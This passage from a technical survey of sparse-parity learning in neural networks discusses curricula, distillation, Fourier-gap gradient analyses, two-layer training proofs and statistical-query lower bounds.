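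The theorem applies only when the block size k grows at least as fast as log n. The irrelevant bits must also be mostly zero, unless the relevant bits make up a constant fraction of the input. With ordinary ±1 irrelevant bits, the theorem covers k = n/16 but not a few relevant bits among thousands. Daniely and Malach's theorem covers smaller numbers of relevant bits, up to about n^(1/10). At k = n/16, however, their lower bound for linear methods is exponential in n, so the gap between networks and bounded linear methods is clear there. For a fixed number of blocks r, the required width is polynomial in n, with an exponent that grows with r.

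### Right bits, wrong function

All these guarantees measure the loss on the same kind of input that the network trained on. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) points out that a fully connected network trained only on biased inputs can fit them almost perfectly and still be wrong half the time on uniform ones, even though it has found which bits the parity depends on.

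If 20 of 100 bits are relevant and each bit is +1 with probability 39/40, a typical input has two or three −1s, while a uniform input has about 50. About 98.7% of biased examples have at most two −1s among the relevant bits, compared with about one uniform input in 5,000. The biased examples therefore cover just one end of the zigzag that maps the sum of the relevant bits to their parity, and nothing in them makes the network continue the pattern. The model of Malach and colleagues avoids this problem only because its module multiplies correctly on every input.

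Cornacchia and Mossel proposed a curriculum, which means training on easier examples first. In the first phase the inputs are biased and the network finds the relevant bits. In the second phase the inputs are uniform and it learns how to combine them. The proofs train layer by layer: the first layer takes one step on a single large biased batch, and then only the output weights train. They proved the result for even k with two losses. The covariance loss is a hinge loss that subtracts the average label and the average output before comparing the two. Leaving out logarithmic factors, and with ε as the target error, the requirements are:

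| | hinge loss | covariance loss |
|---|---|---|
| hidden units | n² | k |
| batch size | n¹⁰/ε² | n²k³/ε² |
| training steps | n⁶/ε² | k⁴/ε² |
| total computation, ε fixed | n¹⁹ | n³k⁸ |
| chance of +1 in the first phase | 1 − (constant)/n | 1 − (constant)/k |

Neither exponent of n depends on k, whereas on uniform inputs alone, gradient methods of limited precision need a number of computations that grows as n to a power proportional to k. For 20 bits out of 100, the n¹⁹ in the hinge-loss figure is still 10³⁸, and checking all of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets would take less computation. The covariance-loss figure is about 3 × 10¹⁶, ignoring constants, which is less than brute force would take.

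Their 2023 experiments used more ordinary training, with squared loss and a two-layer ReLU network of 100 hidden units, on the same problem of 20 bits out of 100. When training started with bits that were +1 with probability 39/40, almost exactly the bias that maximises the covariance, the network learned the parity in 16,000 epochs. Its error on uniform inputs stayed at 1/2 throughout the biased phase and fell rapidly after the switch to uniform inputs. When the bias instead moved toward uniform a little at every step, the error declined slowly. Whether learning looked sudden or gradual therefore depended on the order of the examples. Without a curriculum, the network was still no better than guessing after 25,000 epochs.

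The method assumes that correctly labeled examples are available with whatever bias the learner chooses. It also assumes that the label depends on the same bits in both phases. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed targets, called Hamming mixtures, that violate the second assumption. The label is the parity of one set of bits when the input has few +1s, and of a separate set otherwise. For any fixed number of phases ending with uniform inputs, they found a threshold for "few" at which noisy gradient descent cannot learn the target in polynomial time if the second set grows with n. The earlier phases then give the network information only about the first set, which is the wrong one for uniform inputs. They conjectured that changing the bias continuously would work.

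### A gain from reordering one data set

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, removed the need for a supplier of special examples. In their data set, a small fraction ρ of the inputs have bits of mean μ and so contain few −1s, and the rest are uniform. They call the first kind "sparse" and the second "dense", terms unrelated to the sparsity of the parity. A learner can pick out the sparse inputs without labels by counting −1s. The curriculum trains on these alone at first and then on the whole data set.

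They also replaced the single very large step with many steps of bounded size. With k fixed, a two-layer ReLU network needs a number of steps roughly proportional to n. In the first phase, the relevant first-layer weights drift toward a common value. The other weights stay near zero because the covariance loss gives them no appreciable drift and the random fluctuations in training stay small. The second phase trains only the output weights, which is a convex problem. The proof still relies on layer-wise training, weights that start at zero, fixed biases and a covariance loss. The filter and the step size also use μ, so the learner must know or estimate the bias.

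Abbe and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of steps needed without a curriculum. It applies to fully connected networks of any depth whose parameter count is roughly proportional to n, trained with noise added to the gradients. If ρ is n⁻⁴, such a network needs at least about n² steps, compared with about n with the curriculum. The paper states this for k of at least 6, but for that ρ its general formula gives the n² bound only when k is at least 8.

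This gain is in the number of steps, and it implies little about the number of examples needed. The lower bound assumes batches of at least 1/ρ² examples, or 10¹⁶ when n = 100 and ρ = n⁻⁴. No corresponding proof exists for ordinary stochastic gradient descent without added noise, although Abbe and colleagues do not expect it to do better on regular networks.

Their experiments, also from 2023, used a more practical setup, training all the layers of a network with four hidden layers on parities of 5 bits out of 100. They set μ = 0.98, so a sparse input has about one −1. The curriculum saved the most examples when 1% of the inputs were sparse. When sparse inputs were very rare, standard training needed about a million examples, as many as on uniform data. In a separate test with fresh examples at every step, the curriculum took about the same number of steps whatever ρ was, while standard training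 needed more steps as ρ fell. The curriculum was harmful when half the inputs were sparse, presumably because the mixture already contained enough signal.

The benefit did not extend to every target. For x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₆x₇…x₁₁, the curriculum helped the network learn only the first product. For ½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₂…x₆), it hardly helped, because it mainly affected the product with the fewest bits, and x₁x₂ is easy to learn without it.

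### Tilts that nobody chose

Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, drew each bit's mean at random from the range −η to η instead of having a designer choose the bias. For constant η, they proved that with high probability a two-layer ReLU network learns any given function of k bits, with k fixed, from about n² examples. The proof uses layer-wise training with the covariance loss and measures the error on the biased inputs.

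The randomness matters because any fixed tilt makes the parity easier to learn but leaves some other function hard. At m = 0.5, for instance, the product (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5)(x₃ − 0.5) has no covariance with any single bit. This product is the last term of the expansion above and corresponds to the parity on uniform inputs. A random tilt is unlikely to match any particular hard function. But the amount of training required rises as a power of 1/η, with an exponent that grows with k. As η shrinks toward zero, it approaches the amount required for uniform inputs, about nᵏ⁻¹ in the worst case.

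Cornacchia and colleagues also trained both layers together on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂…x₆, with 50 inputs and 512 hidden units. On uniform inputs, the error dropped early as the network learned x₁, then plateaued. The plateaus gradually disappeared as η increased to 0.5.

Real data are rarely perfectly balanced, so the proofs for biased inputs make the uniform case look less typical, but they don't show that real inputs resemble independent bits with random means. If the available inputs are uniform, one could try to convert them into biased examples. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on learning with errors, a cryptographic problem about noisy linear equations, and leaves open when such a conversion is efficient.

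### What a half-trained teacher reveals

A curriculum can also come from another network, while the inputs stay uniform. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared students that learned only from the finished teacher with students that first learned from copies of the teacher saved partway through its training, called checkpoints.

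Their main example has 6 relevant bits out of 100, a teacher with 50,000 hidden units and a student with 100. The teacher's accuracy stayed flat for millions of steps, then rose sharply between about 9.7 and 10.8 million. During that rise, its outputs correlated much more strongly with the six relevant bits than with the others, but these correlations faded with further training. This makes sense because a finished teacher outputs the parity, which is uncorrelated with any individual bit. A teacher that has found the relevant bits but not completed the zigzag computes some other function of their sum, and most such functions correlate with the individual bits.

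Panigrahi and colleagues then trained students with one intermediate checkpoint as the teacher for a million steps before switching to the final teacher. The student reached 100% accuracy when the checkpoint came from the middle of the rise, at 10.2 million steps, but not when it came from the beginning or end. The researchers made the teacher's outputs nearly identical to hard yes-or-no labels, so the benefit did not come from information about the teacher's confidence. A less accurate teacher was more useful because its mistakes depended on the relevant bits.

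In the theorem, a student needs only about k² log n examples to find the relevant bits from the intermediate teacher, and then about 2ᵏn²k⁴/ε² to learn the parity. A student that uses only a final teacher with loss n⁻ᶜ needs at least about n²ᶜ or nᵏ⁻¹ examples, whichever is smaller. The final teacher's outputs reveal less as its loss falls. The proof covers networks trained one layer at a time on large batches, while the experiments used batches of one example. Only the student saves examples, since the teacher first had to learn the parity from uniform inputs without help.

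The finished teacher still contains the information, however, since its first-layer weights are largest on the relevant bits. Gupta and Karmalkar (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction*, trained the student's hidden layer to match random combinations of the finished teacher's hidden units before training it on the teacher's outputs. On the same problem, with the same network sizes, their student succeeded, while one trained only on the finished teacher's outputs had still not succeeded after 2 million examples. The method did about as well as distillation from a carefully chosen checkpoint. It needs no saved checkpoints but does need access to the teacher's hidden layer. Gupta and Karmalkar also proved a similar reduction in the number of examples needed, again with layer-wise training.

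Four recent papers simplify the label instead of the inputs by supplying intermediate targets, which a parity on uniform inputs lacks. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that revealing one bit of a three-bit parity leaves a two-bit parity, which can be learned from a number of examples roughly proportional to the input length. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a model first learns to write out intermediate steps, then trains on progressively shorter versions until it produces the answer directly. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) adds one bit per phase, so that the model combines its earlier prediction of a shorter parity with the next bit. In its experiments, this did substantially better than a curriculum that changed only the data. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) reports that direct fine-tuning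 on parity gave only spurious success with 250,000 examples and found the right pattern with 11 million, while training on subtasks first needed far fewer.

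## Proofs for uniformly random inputs

On uniformly random inputs, any function that leaves out a relevant bit is uncorrelated with the label. Yet in 2022, Barak and colleagues found experimentally that ordinary networks learned small sparse parities on such inputs, without easier examples or a teacher. They explained this by showing that a network's first gradient can still distinguish the relevant bits, because each ReLU unit is on for some inputs and off for others.

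### What one unit's gradient contains

When the network's output is zero, the gradient on the weight from bit i depends on the average of y·xᵢ over the inputs that switch the unit on. If bit i is relevant, it appears twice in y·xᵢ and cancels, leaving the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits. Otherwise, y·xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. So the gradient measures how strongly the unit's on/off state correlates with that product.

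A Fourier coefficient of a function is its correlation, over uniform inputs, with the parity of a set of bits. The coefficient's order is the number of bits in the set. Every function of n bits is a sum of parities weighted by these coefficients. For example, a majority vote of three bits equals (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. The product term appears because the vote applies a threshold to the sum of the bits, and a threshold is not linear. A ReLU unit's on/off state is also a threshold, so it can correlate with products of bits in the same way.

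Barak and colleagues began with a single ReLU unit whose weights are all 1, trained with the correlation loss. The unit is on when more than half of the bits are +1. Suppose that there are five bits and that the label is x₁x₂. The unit is on for 16 of the 32 inputs, and counting them gives the following:

| bit | y·xᵢ | on-inputs where y·xᵢ = +1 | on-inputs where y·xᵢ = −1 | average over all 32 inputs |
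|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (relevant) | x₂ | 11 | 5 | 3/16 |
| x₃ (irrelevant) | x₁x₂x₃ | 7 | 9 | −1/16 |

By symmetry, x₂ has the same average as x₁, and x₄ and x₅ have the same average as x₃. A gradient step with learning rate 1 therefore raises both relevant weights by 3/16 and lowers the three irrelevant ones by 1/16. This unit cannot represent the parity by itself, but its gradient distinguishes the two relevant bits from the other three.

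The Fourier gap is the difference in size between the two kinds of coefficient, which is 1/8 here. It arises because higher-order coefficients of a majority vote are smaller. The vote weights all bits equally, so all coefficients of the same order are equal. Their squares add up to at most 1, by Parseval's identity, so each coefficient must be smaller when there are more products of that order. There are C(n,k−1) products of k − 1 bits, which limits each coefficient to roughly n^(−(k−1)/2) when k is fixed. There are about n² times as many products of k + 1 bits, so their coefficients are about n times smaller. For odd n and even k, the exact ratio is (n − k)/(k − 1), which is 3 in the example and about 16 for four relevant bits out of 51.

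Barak and colleagues proved that the gap is of order n^(−(k−1)/2). If the estimate of each gradient entry is off by less than half the gap, the k entries with the largest absolute values are the relevant ones. An average over m examples has an error of about 1/√m, so this takes about n^(k−1) examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

With 51 bits, the typical sampling error equals half the gap at about 660 examples for k = 2 and about 1.7 million for k = 4. Reliable identification takes several times as many examples. Each example contributes to n gradient entries, so the total work is about nᵏ. This is close to the statistical-query limit.

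This unit works only for even k. When n is odd, flipping all the bits reverses a majority vote but leaves a product of an even number of bits unchanged, so the majority's coefficients of order 2, 4 and so on are zero. For odd k, the gradient depends only on these coefficients and so contains no signal. Adding a bias can restore the signal. For example, with seven bits, three of them relevant, and a bias that turns the unit on only when at least five bits are +1, the average is 5/128 for a relevant bit and −3/128 for an irrelevant one.

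### A theorem for two-layer networks

For even k and odd n, Barak and colleagues extended this observation to a two-layer ReLU network trained with the hinge loss. As in Daniely and Malach's procedure, units start in pairs that cancel, the first step replaces the initial first-layer weights with the negative gradient, and only the output weights train after that. But here each initial first-layer weight is +1 or −1 at random, and the gradients come from finite batches. The first step also uses a very large learning rate, about 109 for n = 51 and k = 4, to compensate for a tiny gradient.

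Random initial signs change the signs of the coefficients but not their sizes. If a unit's k relevant weights all start with the same sign, which happens with probability 2^(1−k), the step sets them all to 1/(2k) or all to −1/(2k). For n = 51 and k = 4, each relevant weight then has size 0.125, and each irrelevant weight has size 0.008. The 47 irrelevant bits together add noise of about 0.055 to the unit's weighted sum, while flipping one relevant bit changes the sum by 0.25, so the unit responds mainly to the sum of the relevant bits, as the zigzag construction requires. Biases drawn from a list of evenly spaced values put the bends in the right places.

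For a target loss ε, and leaving out constants, the theorem requires:

- a width r of 2ᵏ·k·log(k/ε), which doesn't grow with n;
- a batch size of nᵏ·log(n/ε);
- k³r²n/ε² steps according to the main text, or k³rn²/ε² according to the proof in the appendix;
- an input length n of at least k⁴·log(nk/ε).

The batch size is nᵏ rather than n^(k−1) because the network keeps its irrelevant first-layer weights, and their sampling errors add up. Each error must therefore be about √n times smaller, which takes n times as many examples. The smaller batch would be enough for someone who could read the gradient and keep only its k largest entries. Only the first step needs the larger batch. The convergence argument for the output weights would work with one example per step.

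The appendix contains an error in the second stage. For k = 4, the stated output weights produce the wrong sign at four of the five possible sums of the relevant bits. Adding one more unit, with a bias from the same list, makes a correct combination possible with output weights no larger than the proof allows, so the theorem still holds.

The theorem doesn't explain all the experimental results, since networks also succeeded with batches of a single example and with ordinary random initial weights. With small batches, the signal must accumulate over many steps, while the weights, and therefore the on/off functions, keep changing. With unequal initial weights, each unit's on/off function is a weighted vote of the input bits. A proof would have to show that the coefficients of order k − 1 are still large enough, and Barak and colleagues describe such lower bounds as "particularly elusive".

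Later work showed that the choice of ±1 weights matters a great deal when k is large. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that if the weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, as is common in practice, a unit's squared coefficient on any set of k bits is less than 6e^(−k/4) on average, so it shrinks exponentially with k. By contrast, a majority vote of an odd number n of bits has a coefficient of about 1/√n on the product of all of them. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) found that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the product of all n bits with ±1 initial weights, but with Gaussian weights it cannot do so in a polynomial number of steps of noisy gradient descent with the correlation loss.

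Neither result implies that Gaussian weights fail for sparse parities. A squared coefficient of an on/off function can't exceed 1/4, and Shoshani and Shamir's bound falls below that only when k is at least 13. For three or four relevant bits, there is no proof that the coefficients are large enough.

### Why accuracy stays flat

In the two-layer theorem, the network finds the relevant bits in one very large gradient step. Ordinary training takes many small steps, and accuracy typically stays near 50% for most of them before rising sharply. To explain this pattern, Barak and colleagues analysed a simpler model whose training they could follow exactly. They divided the input bits into k equal blocks, each containing one relevant bit. The model takes a weighted sum of the bits in each block and multiplies the k sums together.

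With the correlation loss, the population gradient is easy to compute because the blocks are independent. For a relevant weight, its size is the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks. For an irrelevant weight, it is exactly zero. If all the weights start at 1, the relevant ones remain equal to each other, and their common value w obeys

dw/dt = w^(k−1),

where t is training time in the limit of very small steps. For k = 3 the solution is w = 1/(1 − t), which grows slowly at first and diverges at t = 1.

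Whether the model predicts well depends on how w compares with the noise from the irrelevant bits. With 100 inputs per block, each block has 99 irrelevant bits with weight 1, and their sum has a typical size of √99, or about 10. The relevant weight reaches 10 only at t = 0.9. If the noise is treated as normally distributed, the accuracy develops as follows:

| time t | relevant weight w | accuracy |
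|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |
| 0.98 | 50 | nearly 100% |

The weight changes smoothly throughout, but accuracy hardly changes until the signal is comparable to the noise. The prediction is correct only when zero or two of the three blocks are wrong, so small advantages in each block multiply to a much smaller overall advantage.

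Barak and colleagues proved that, when k is at least 3, the share of training time before the error falls to 49% approaches 100% as the blocks get larger. The share rises slowly for k = 3. With 100 inputs per block, it is about 71%, compared with about 96% for k = 4.

The theorem is about the error rate, but the correlation loss falls from the start. For k = 3 its average is −w³, which goes from −1 at t = 0 to −8 at t = 0.5. The output on individual examples typically has a size of about 1,000, so detecting this drop would take roughly 20,000 examples. In this model, the early progress is therefore far too small relative to the noise to appear in an ordinary training curve.

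For the same model, they also proved that stochastic gradient descent succeeds with any batch size, even one example. The bound on the number of steps grows as the (2k − 1)th power of the block size. For k = 3 and 100 inputs per block, that is about 10¹⁰, even before constants. There are only a million possible hidden sets of that size, so brute force would be much faster than the bound guarantees for gradient descent. With random ±1 initial weights, the proof covers only the half of starting points at which the product of the relevant weights is positive.

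The model also leaves out half of the problem, which is learning to combine the relevant bits once they are found, because it multiplies the block sums by design. It shows how steady weight growth can produce a plateau followed by a jump, but not how a ReLU network builds the zigzag.

### Two bits, with both layers training together

If k is 2, the equation becomes dw/dt = w, and the relevant weights grow exponentially instead of diverging in finite time. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that something similar happens in a ReLU network under nearly standard training. The task is two-bit XOR, where the label is +1 when the two relevant bits differ. The network has no biases, and both layers start with small weights and train at the same learning rate. Training uses fresh batches and the logistic loss, which is similar to the hinge loss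 but smooth.

At first, the network's output is close to zero, so the slope of the loss with respect to the output is close to −y on every example, and the units train almost independently. The gradient on a unit's first relevant weight depends on how the unit's on/off state correlates with the second relevant bit. That correlation is roughly proportional to the unit's weight on the second bit, so a larger second weight makes the first change faster, and vice versa.

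In a unit with a positive output weight, w₁ − w₂ grows and w₁ + w₂ shrinks, so the unit comes to respond to inputs where the two bits differ. The reverse happens in a unit with a negative output weight. The growing combination increases exponentially, at a rate of about 0.4 per unit of training time. In a typical unit it starts at about 1/√n of the length of the weight vector, so it needs about 1.25·ln n units of training time to catch up with the rest of the vector. For n = 10,000, this is about 11.5 units.

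Glasgow has to show that interference from the other units doesn't drown out this weak signal. She compares each input with the one obtained by flipping both relevant bits, which leaves the label unchanged. Most of the interference is the same for both inputs, so it cancels. By the end of this phase, for each of the four patterns of the two relevant bits, at least a tenth of all units respond to that pattern and have most of their weight on the relevant bits.

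In the second phase, the two layers reinforce each other. A unit's first-layer weights grow at a rate proportional to its output weight, and its output weight grows at a rate proportional to the unit's response. Units that respond mainly to the relevant bits therefore grow exponentially, and faster than the rest. If the output weights stayed fixed and equal in size, growth would be linear, and units dominated by irrelevant bits might grow just as fast. Glasgow notes that the proof would not work in that case. Training also balances the four patterns, because the loss is steepest for the pattern that the network classifies least confidently, so the units that respond to that pattern grow fastest.

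The whole process uses n examples, up to logarithmic factors, while the tangent kernel needs about n². Earlier proofs that n examples suffice for XOR required networks of infinite or exponential width, modified the network and its training, or used an algorithm that relied on knowing the coordinate system.

The guarantee is weaker for any particular n than this comparison suggests, because the final loss approaches zero only as n grows. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) states that reaching a loss of ε requires n to be at least exp((1/ε)^C) for some constant C. Even if C were 1, a loss of 0.1 would require about 22,000 input bits. Glasgow's proof also needs batches of more than n examples, and Glasgow left open the case of one example per step.

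Two-bit XOR on uniform inputs has no easier partial solution. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) adds one, a feature that correlates with the label but is not part of the XOR rule. The paper also trains both layers together, and its main result is that stochastic gradient descent prioritizes the shortcut.

### Removing the irrelevant weights

For general k, Kou and colleagues reduced the number of examples to about n^(k−1), the number at which a majority unit's gradient first identifies the bits. By their count, Barak and colleagues' theorem uses about n^(k+1), which is the batch size times the number of steps in the main text. The improvement required a different activation function and update rule.

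Their units output zᵏ instead of ReLU(z), where z is the weighted sum of the inputs. The slope of zᵏ is proportional to z^(k−1), and expanding z^(k−1) never gives a product of more than k − 1 different bits. The coefficients of order k + 1 are therefore exactly zero, and so are the population gradients on irrelevant weights. The initial gradient on a relevant weight is ±k!, which doesn't shrink as n grows. But the unit's output and the sampling noise both grow with n. The signal-to-noise ratio is again about n^(−(k−1)/2), so training still requires about n^(k−1) examples.

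The update uses only the sign of each gradient entry and ignores entries below a threshold. At every step, weight decay shrinks all the weights by a fixed proportion, and the sign of the gradient then moves some of them by a fixed amount. The initial weights are all ±1, and the output weights are ±1 and stay fixed. There are three outcomes:

- If a unit's output weight equals the product of its initial relevant weights, the gradient exactly offsets the decay, and those relevant weights stay at ±1.
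- If the output weight has the opposite sign, the gradient adds to the decay, and the relevant weights shrink even faster.
- Irrelevant weights have gradients below the threshold in every unit, so they decay exponentially.

After a number of steps proportional to k·log n, only the relevant weights in the first group of units are still appreciable. These units already compute the parity. For k = 2, with equal numbers of units of each kind, their combined output is proportional to

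2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)² = 8x₁x₂.

In general, one unit for each of the 2ᵏ sign patterns gives k!·2ᵏ times the parity. The network must be wide enough to contain all the patterns in roughly equal numbers, and a width of a constant times 5ᵏ is enough, regardless of n. The main theorem therefore doesn't train the output layer, although Kou and colleagues prove a similar result in which it trains at a lower rate.

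These choices limit what the result implies about ordinary networks. The activation function is matched to k, so the designer must know k in advance. Taking the sign of each entry also works only if the relevant features are individual input bits. If the inputs were rotated so that each relevant feature was a mixture of many coordinates, the threshold would no longer separate signal from noise. Kou and colleagues acknowledge this and describe an extension to ReLU as challenging.

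The exponent k − 1 also depends on drawing the examples independently. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026), successive inputs form a random walk, so each one closely resembles the last. For any fixed k, a two-layer ReLU network with about n units then learns the parity in about n steps, using batches of about n examples and a loss that links successive examples. The order of the examples provides information that independent samples lack, because flipping a bit changes the label exactly when that bit is relevant.

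### Trading width for precision

Giving each unit fewer inputs could also strengthen the signal. A majority vote over s bits has coefficients of about s^(−(k−1)/2) on products of k − 1 of those bits, so the coefficients are larger when s is smaller. But a unit can help identify a relevant bit only if its inputs include the other k − 1 relevant bits, so using fewer inputs per unit requires more units. Sparse initialization, in which each unit starts with only a few nonzero weights, relies on the same trade-off.

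Singh and colleagues worked out this trade-off for tanh units when each gradient entry has an error of up to τ. Their construction uses about (n/s)^(k−1)·log n units with s inputs each, and it finds all the relevant bits from a single round of gradients. At one extreme, each unit receives all n bits and a number of units proportional to k is enough, but τ² must be as small as n^(−(k−1)). At the other, about n^(k−1) units cover every set of k − 1 bits, and a constant τ is sufficient.

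If 3 of 100 bits are relevant and each unit has 100 inputs, the units' coefficients are about 1/100, and averaging the error down to that level takes about 10,000 examples. With 10 inputs per unit, the coefficients are about 1/10 and about 100 examples are enough, but the network needs more units, by a factor of about 100 times a logarithm. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the width times the number of examples stays at about n^(k−1), which is 10,000 for n = 100 and k = 3.

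They also proved a lower bound on the width needed by any learner whose first layer doesn't change when all the gradient readings are zero. Because many units might do nearly the same thing, they measure width by the number of distinct directions needed to approximate all the units' outputs, which they call the effective width. If it is too small, at least two hidden sets are consistent with readings of zero everywhere, and the first layer never moves. The required effective width is about n^(k−1)·τ², which matches the construction up to logarithmic factors. This bound holds only for a version of effective width that ignores the signs of the weights. For the ordinary version, their lower bound is smaller by a factor of n, and they don't know whether a network could exploit the difference.

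Applying this to real training requires assuming that the first layer stays the same while the examples accumulate, because only then does averaging N examples reduce τ² to about 1/N. In real training, the first layer changes. Singh and colleagues tested the idea on three-bit parities with inputs of 5 to 11 bits. They summed an estimate of the effective width over all training steps until the network succeeded, and the totals grew roughly as n², as predicted. This is weak support, because the inputs were so short and the estimate is only an upper bound on the true effective width.

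The experiments also suggest that a network need not pass through a complicated stage to reach a simple solution. Networks with small initial weights succeeded with little or no temporary increase in effective width. A larger effective width kept speeding up the fit to the training data, but beyond some point it no longer sped up success on new data. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because the output layer fits the training examples so quickly that little error is left to drive changes in the first layer.

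### What "first find, then use" means in each proof

We can describe all these analyses as showing that the network first finds the relevant bits and then uses them, but the processes involved are quite different. In every case, a unit starts with the relevant bits making up only about 1/√n of its weight, and training must raise that share until the signal exceeds the noise.

In Barak and colleagues' two-layer theorem, one step makes the first layer single out the relevant bits by replacing its old weights. The proof assumes the output weights are zero right after this step, so the loss is still exactly 1 even though the first layer has already found the bits. The two stages are separate because the procedure trains the layers separately. In the product network, the relevant weights grow while the irrelevant ones stay the same, and no second stage is needed. Kou and colleagues' network also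 needs no second stage, but its relevant weights never grow. The correct combination is already present in the random initial weights, and training removes the weights that obscure it.

Glasgow's proof is the only one in which two phases emerge from training both layers together in the usual way, and even there the boundary between them is gradual. The same units that find the bits keep growing until they dominate the output. Singh and colleagues' bounds concern the stage of finding the bits and do not show how efficiently a real optimizer would use the information.

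None of these networks first learns a simpler predictor that omits a relevant bit, since no such predictor beats guessing on uniform inputs. The proofs therefore support gradual learning only as a claim about the weights. Glasgow and the product-network analysis track steady growth in the weights over time, but in the two-layer theorem for general k, the network finds the relevant bits in a single gradient step. None of the proofs shows that the relevant weights grow steadily during the plateau in the case experimenters study most, a ReLU network learning a parity of three or more bits with small batches and ordinary initial weights.

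## Impossibility proofs and what they leave open

For general k, the proofs for independent, uniform examples require at least about n^(k−1) examples. Because of a lower bound, methods that work with averages can hardly succeed with fewer. The argument is short and goes back to Michael Kearns, who introduced the statistical-query model in the 1990s.

### How little a noisy average reveals

A statistical query is a function q(x, y) of one example, with values between −1 and 1. The learner submits the query and receives its average over all examples, with an error of up to τ, called the tolerance. The learner never has access to individual examples. If gradients are bounded, each gradient entry is such an average, so one training step on a network with p weights amounts to p queries.

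Since y is +1 or −1, we can write any query as a(x) + y·b(x), where a and b also have values between −1 and 1. The average of a(x) doesn't depend on which set is hidden, and the average of y·b(x) is the Fourier coefficient of b on the hidden set. By Parseval's identity, the squares of these coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² sets can have a coefficient larger than τ.

For every other set, the average of a(x) alone is an acceptable reply. If the learner receives this reply whenever the rules allow it, each query eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates. Choosing queries based on earlier replies doesn't help, because the learner could have predicted those replies without any data. There are C(n,k) candidates, so T queries find a randomly chosen hidden set with probability at most about T/(τ²·C(n,k)). Barak and colleagues state the result as a requirement that T/τ² be at least of order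 n^k.

Averaging 1/τ² examples gives an error of about τ, so T/τ² is roughly the number of queries times the number of examples averaged for each reply. This product must be about as large as the number of candidate sets. With 3 relevant bits out of 50 and a tolerance of 0.1, each query eliminates at most 100 of the 19,600 candidates, so the learner needs about 196 queries. In this sense, a learner that sees only noisy averages can't do much better than checking every set.

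### What happens as k grows

As k grows, the number of candidates rises quickly and the signal in the gradient shrinks. The exact formula that Barak and colleagues use for majority votes gives the values below for a ReLU unit with 101 inputs and initial weights of ±1. The last column is again the number of examples at which the typical sampling error equals half the Fourier gap.

| relevant bits k | candidate sets | gradient on a relevant bit | examples |
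|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,050 | 0.04 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 4.1 million | 0.0004 | 13 million |
| 6 | 1.3 billion | 0.000012 | 14 billion |
| 8 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁵ |

The scaling n^(−(k−1)/2) alone would give a signal of about 10⁻⁹ for n = 100 and k = 10, which would require about 10¹⁸ examples. This estimate is too high because it omits factors that depend only on k, but even 10¹⁵ examples would be impractical. Yet sixty examples contain enough information to almost certainly rule out all but one of the 1.9 × 10¹³ candidates.

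The statistical-query bound is weaker than the figures in this table. A network with a million weights that trains for a million steps makes 10¹² queries, so for k = 10 the bound allows it to succeed with a tolerance as coarse as 0.2. The bound becomes severe for larger k. With 50 relevant bits out of 101, there are about 2 × 10²⁹ candidates, and the same network would need a tolerance of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which requires roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ examples per step.

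Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a similar limit directly for gradient descent with random noise of size σ added to each gradient. For a randomly chosen k-sparse parity, the error rate is at least

1/2 − (J/σ) · (1/m + 1/C(n,k))^(1/4),

where m is the batch size and J is the total size of the steps that the network would take if its labels were random. The term 1/C(n,k) is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen parities, which are uncorrelated unless they are identical. The bound holds for any architecture and any initial weights. If the size of the network, the number of steps and 1/σ all grow at most polynomially, and m is large enough, noisy gradient descent can therefore learn a typical k-sparse parity only while C(n,k) also grows polynomially.

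The bound depends heavily on the batch size. With batches of 1,000 examples, the bracketed factor, raised to the power 1/4, is at least 0.18 however many candidates there are, so the bound is uninformative unless J is small compared with σ.

### Networks that escape the bound

The weakness for small batches reflects a real limit on what can be proved. In the same paper, Abbe and Sandon constructed networks that can imitate any efficient learning algorithm when trained on one example per step. The architecture and initial weights don't depend on the hidden set. Such a network could imitate Gaussian elimination, so it can learn parities of any size in polynomially many steps, even with limited noise in the gradients. A little noise doesn't hide the information in a single example's gradient, whereas averaging over many examples cancels almost everything that depends on the hidden set.

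*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how this depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ to which the computer rounds each gradient entry. Its construction recovers single examples from batch averages. The learner queries the fraction of examples in a batch that start with a given string of bits. The true fraction is a multiple of 1/b, so if the error is below 1/(2b), rounding gives the exact count. The learner lengthens the string one bit at a time, using a fresh batch for each query, until exactly one example in the current batch matches. It can then read off that example's remaining bits and label. The number of batches needed is roughly proportional to n.

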